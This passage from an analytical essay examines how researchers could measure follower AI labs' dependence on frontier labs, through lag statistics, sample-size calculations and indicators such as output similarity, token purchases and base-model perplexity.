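Many in Washington respond to the uncertainty by trying to increase the lead before any slowdown. When Qian asked people there how far ahead would be far enough to slow down safely, none had a clear answer, and Amodei calls in his essay for a lead that is "as large as possible". If lagging developers depended more on the frontier labs, a smaller lead would be enough. On IFP's 13-month baseline, the leaders might be able to slow down by considerably more than their apparent lead.

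Stopping frontier development would be a risky way to find out how much followers depend on it. Suppose the frontier in the running example stops completely at 160. For the next six months, a follower that can only copy and a follower that needs no help both gain 2 points a month, because the copier is still working through what the leaders did before they stopped. Both reach 160 at the same time. The copier then stalls and the independent follower moves ahead, but by the time this difference appears, the leaders have already lost their lead.

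## Why the effect is hard to measure now, and which indicators would show it

Nobody will stop frontier development to test how it affects followers, so the evidence has to come from what developers do anyway. An ideal test would compare two similar followers, only one of which had learned from the frontier labs, but no such pair exists. Followers' lags also vary so much from one release to the next that a moderate change could go unnoticed for years.

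### No follower is untouched

Among the large followers, ByteDance comes closest to independence from the frontier labs because it avoids distilling closed models, but it could still learn from open-weight models and from DeepSeek's example. Ai2 publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can see what it borrowed, including the outputs of other models it used to train Olmo 3.

Followers that borrowed different amounts also differ in other ways. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was almost four months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies and Moonshot is a start-up that rents its chips. We would expect this result if Moonshot had learned a lot from Claude and Amazon had not. But the companies also differ in staff and experience, and Ergo may have learned from other models too.

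Leaders and followers also speed up for the same reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier's ECI scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and the length of the tasks that models can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and the labs' growing use of RL. A follower that took up RL then would have sped up too, whether or not it got the idea from OpenAI. The two dates are six months apart, about as long as Chinese developers' average lag, so we can't tell from the order of events who followed whom.

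Compute is another shared cause. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American labs hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much either. If so, we don't need copying to explain why the lag has stayed steady, though we might still need it to explain why the lag is so short. But Epoch AI lacks good data on the labs' total compute. It has better data on the compute behind individual models, where the gap has grown somewhat.

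Frontier labs also adopt ideas from smaller developers. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a new method, and both DeepSeek and a frontier lab use it in their next models. Both models improve at about the same time, and in the benchmark data DeepSeek appears to be keeping up with the frontier lab, even though the frontier lab copied the method from DeepSeek.

### How many releases a test would need

Even a single model's score is imprecise. At Moonshot's usual pace of 13.8 points a year, the 90% interval around scaling01's preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 spans

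$$\frac{158.2-153.9}{13.8}\times 12\approx 3.7\ \text{months}$$

of Moonshot's progress.

Scores at the frontier can be even less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. If this measure doubles about every four months, as scaling01 reports, the interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress.

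Comparing two models on the same tests removes some of this error, because an unusual selection of tests can shift both scores together. Epoch AI therefore compares models within each random resample of its data. But the measured lag still depends on which index researchers choose. K3's lag was about three times as long on ECI as on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Raschka gets a figure in between, about three months, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index and counting to the day the weights came out.

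Lags also vary between releases even when the method stays the same. Raschka gives lags for five flagship open-weight models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. They average 107 days, with a standard deviation of 46 days, or 1.5 months. The one-month fall in Moonshot's lag between K3 and K3.1 Pro is well within this variation.

A standard formula gives the number of releases we would need to detect a change. If lags have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ months and we want to detect a change of $\Delta$ months in the average, we need about

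$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

releases before the change and the same number after it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The table uses Raschka's spread and a larger, purely illustrative one of 2.5 months. The larger one may be more realistic for a varied group of followers, since the Chinese lag on ECI has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

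| Change in average lag | Releases needed on each side, $\sigma=1.5$ | Releases needed on each side, $\sigma=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 | 98 |
| 2 months | 9 | 25 |
| 4 months | 3 | 7 |
| 6.5 months | 1 | 3 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because with so few releases the test also has to allow for not knowing the spread. This raises the requirement in the bottom right-hand cell from three releases to about four.

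Twenty-five releases is a lot. Including K3, Moonshot released six models with ECI scores between July 2025 and July 2026, or one every 2.4 months. At that pace, it would take five years to collect 25 releases after a cut. Pooling five similar labs would reduce that to a year if their releases were independent, but they aren't. One new Claude model can change several followers' lags at once, the followers learn from each other, and a lab's successive models often share the same pretraining. If the lags of five labs had a correlation of 0.5, their five releases would be worth only

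$$\frac{5}{1+4\times0.5}\approx1.7$$

independent ones, and we would need three times as many.

The formula also assumes that the lag jumps on the day of the cut and then stays constant, but in practice it would grow gradually. If it rose evenly by 6.5 months over a year, the average change during that year would be 3.25 months, and the number of releases needed on each side would rise from three to ten. Several labs together could produce that many in a year. A complete and lasting cut could therefore have a visible effect fairly soon after the first affected models came out, if followers depend on the leaders as much as IFP estimates. A partial cut that adds a month or two could go undetected for years.

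To measure the gap, scaling01 prefers fitting a smooth line through many models, which reduces noise, but notes that this can hide breaks in a trend. A cut in access should cause such a break, so anyone looking for one should also examine individual releases.

### Seven possible indicators

Researchers could look for dependence in narrower data than the overall lag. Most of the tests below are inferred from what is known about how followers learn. Only two, marked in the table, have been used in roughly this way.

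| Indicator | If dependence is high | If dependence is low | Who could collect the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to frontier jumps and pauses | Follower changes speed after a delay | Follower keeps its own pace | Anyone, from scores and release dates | Inference from ChinaTalk's scenarios |
| Gains by subject | Progress slows most where outputs are hidden | No such pattern | Epoch AI, CAISI, AISI | Inference from ChinaTalk's account of what stays visible |
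| Private tests | Lag grows after a cut | Lag stays the same | Owners of the tests | Proposed for measuring lag; use here is an inference |
| Similarity of outputs | Progress slows as the resemblance fades | Resemblance fades, progress continues | Anyone who can query the models | Proposed as a sign of distillation |
| Spending on experiments | Low share of compute, rising after a cut | High share, unchanged by a cut | Followers and their investors | Epoch AI uses a version of it |
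| Purchases of frontier tokens | Follower keeps buying at higher prices | Follower buys less and keeps its pace | Frontier labs, resellers | Inference |
| Base-model perplexity | Finished model is closer to the frontier than its base model | Both are equally far behind | Anyone, for open base models | OpenAI proposes it for pacing; use here is an inference |

We can already try the first indicator, which is the most direct. METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025. If Moonshot simply repeated the frontier's progress six months later, its own pace should have doubled from about April 2026. By the ECI scores given earlier, Moonshot gained 3.9 points in the 87 days between K2.6 and K3, or 16.5 points a year. But given K3's interval alone, the true pace could be anywhere from 9.5 to 27.7 points a year. That range includes both Moonshot's usual pace of 13.8 and twice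 that, so it will take several more releases to tell whether its pace has doubled.

Anthropic's acceleration is also clearest in its unreleased models, so a follower that learns only from released models might speed up later than assumed in this test.

Pauses are worse indicators than jumps, because outsiders usually have to take the lab's word for them. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. Followers wouldn't have noticed this pause anyway, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. A slowdown would affect them only when the next model came out late.

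A legal requirement would make a better test. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. That would affect all the American leaders at once, from a publicly known date. But even if followers eventually fell the full three months behind their old trend, detecting the change would take 11 releases on each side, based on the formula with $\sigma=2.5$.

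Comparing subjects within the same model avoids some of these problems. A chip shortage or a late release affects a model's mathematics and its coding together, whereas hidden reasoning should, on ChinaTalk's account, hurt mathematics more. The quantity to watch is

$$(\text{maths lag}-\text{coding lag})_{\text{after}}-(\text{maths lag}-\text{coding lag})_{\text{before}}$$

which should be positive if followers relied on the hidden reasoning.

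Followers were already weaker in advanced mathematics, so we have to subtract the earlier difference between the two lags. In July, K3 was well behind on FrontierMath but level with Fable 5 at writing efficient chip code, according to scaling01. Anyone who first measured the lags in 2027 might blame the safeguards for a weakness that predates them. The test could also miss real dependence, because mathematics is easy to grade automatically and a follower that loses access to the hidden reasoning can replace some of it with its own RL. And if one subject advances faster at the frontier, the lags will diverge without any change in what followers can copy.

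Private tests are useful mainly because followers find them harder to prepare for. A long lag on them does not by itself show dependence, since a follower could do badly after tuning its own RL to public benchmarks. A change in the lag after a cut is more informative, but it has to be compared with the earlier trend. The gap between open-weight and closed models was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had already been growing for more than a year before the autumn cuts.

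The method behind that result also records a lag only once an open-weight model reaches a new score. If followers stalled completely, it would record no new lags, just when dependence was highest. Analysts can avoid this by also recording the scores that followers have yet to reach and how long ago a closed model reached each one.

### Resemblance, budgets and purchases

Tracking how closely a follower's outputs resemble a frontier model's over time might show how much the follower gained from that model, which a single comparison can't. Suppose each new Kimi model resembled the latest Claude until autumn 2026 and resembled it less from then on. If Kimi's progress also slowed, that would suggest that Claude's outputs had mattered; if it didn't, they probably hadn't mattered much.

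The main problem is that a model's resemblance to a frontier model can fade even if its developer still has access to frontier outputs. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, which would make Kimi less like Claude without cutting off its supply of frontier outputs. A developer can also rewrite the text before training on it. Researchers therefore need to compare each follower's model with several possible teacher models. They also need to save samples of the models' answers now, because the evidence can disappear quickly. K3 stopped calling itself Claude within days, so a later test would have missed that behavior.

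Epoch AI takes MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments as a sign that borrowed ideas are not enough. The spending is good evidence against the most extreme form of dependence, in which followers only copy.

The share of compute used for experiments is weaker evidence about less extreme dependence. Suppose a frontier lab uses 300 units of compute for experiments and 100 for final runs, while a follower uses 30 and 10. Both use three-quarters of their compute for experiments, but the frontier lab can try ten times as much, and the follower may be choosing experiments that already worked at the frontier lab. A follower that saves compute by copying can also use the savings for other experiments, leaving the share unchanged. It would help to know what the experiments were for, since a lab that lost its source of ideas should test more approaches that fail, but only the lab has those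 records.

Purchases have the opposite problem, because the quantities are large but don't show how much developers need. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If MiniMax had lost 90% of that supply, it would still have had more than twice the amount needed to distill R1.

The price of access could show dependence better than the amount bought. An AI developer that can easily do without Claude should stop buying when access becomes expensive or risky, while one that needs it should pay more or look for a similar supplier. The Chinese resellers that ChinaTalk describes presumably advertise their prices, so outsiders might be able to track them without seeing anyone's logs. But ordinary programmers buy from the same resellers, so prices could rise because programmers want more access, or because Anthropic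 has closed more accounts, with no change in what AI developers would pay.

### What perplexity can add

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it lets us separate the quality of a follower's pretraining from what happens afterwards. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of $e^{0.69}=2$, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

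OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68–0.70.

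Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers measure it on different test data, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, and as models approach that limit, small improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

A measure that misses progress after pretraining is seriously flawed as a basis for limiting AI development. Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that log-perplexity does not depend on RL. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have log-perplexities of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of ECI. GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5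 before the more capable o3.

The same flaw is useful for measuring dependence, however. Followers do most of their deliberate distillation after pretraining, so it should raise a model's ability without much improving its base model's perplexity. If a follower's base model is as good as the frontier's was twelve months ago, but its finished model is only six months behind, the follower must have made up the difference after pretraining. It could have done so through distillation or through unusually good RL of its own.

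Outsiders can test this on followers that publish their base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their base models' log-perplexity on text newer than any of their training data, adjusting for the different ways that models divide text into tokens. Then he fitted

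$$\text{ECI}=a+b\,(\text{log-perplexity})+c\,(\text{release date})$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain among models with equally good base models, came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, interval 35% to 75%) is independent of better text prediction.

Training on frontier outputs after pretraining should matter most in that half, so the half gives a rough upper limit on how much of the followers' recent pace such training could explain. The actual share must be smaller, because that half also includes the followers' own RL. The limit doesn't cover any frontier-written text in the pretraining data, which could improve the base model.

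Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, which partly eases the concern that the result depends on the choice of test data. The equation explains 90% of the variation in ECI. But 19 models is a small sample, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing because it was too large for his machine. Restricting the analysis to a single lab can change the result considerably, though always within the margin of error.

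Comparing followers directly with the frontier is harder, because closed labs don't publish their base models. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own data, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Chinese labs did the same, we could compare their lag before and after post-training. They might not want to, and a developer can make its model's perplexity understate how capable the model is. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

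Perplexity might also help separate the effects of the two shocks of autumn 2026. A shortage of chips should slow how fast followers' base models improve, while a shortage of frontier outputs should mainly reduce what followers gain at a given perplexity. The separation is imperfect because RL also needs chips, so researchers would have to account for how much compute each lab used after pretraining.

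Repeating Ivanov's analysis on models trained after the cuts would be a reasonable test. The interval around his estimate of a 6.9-point yearly gain implies a standard error of about 1.1. If the gain had fallen by half and a second sample were equally precise, the difference would be 3.45 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the test would have about a 60% chance of detecting it. The models in Ivanov's sample came out over 18 months, so a second sample that began in early 2027 would be complete in mid-2028.
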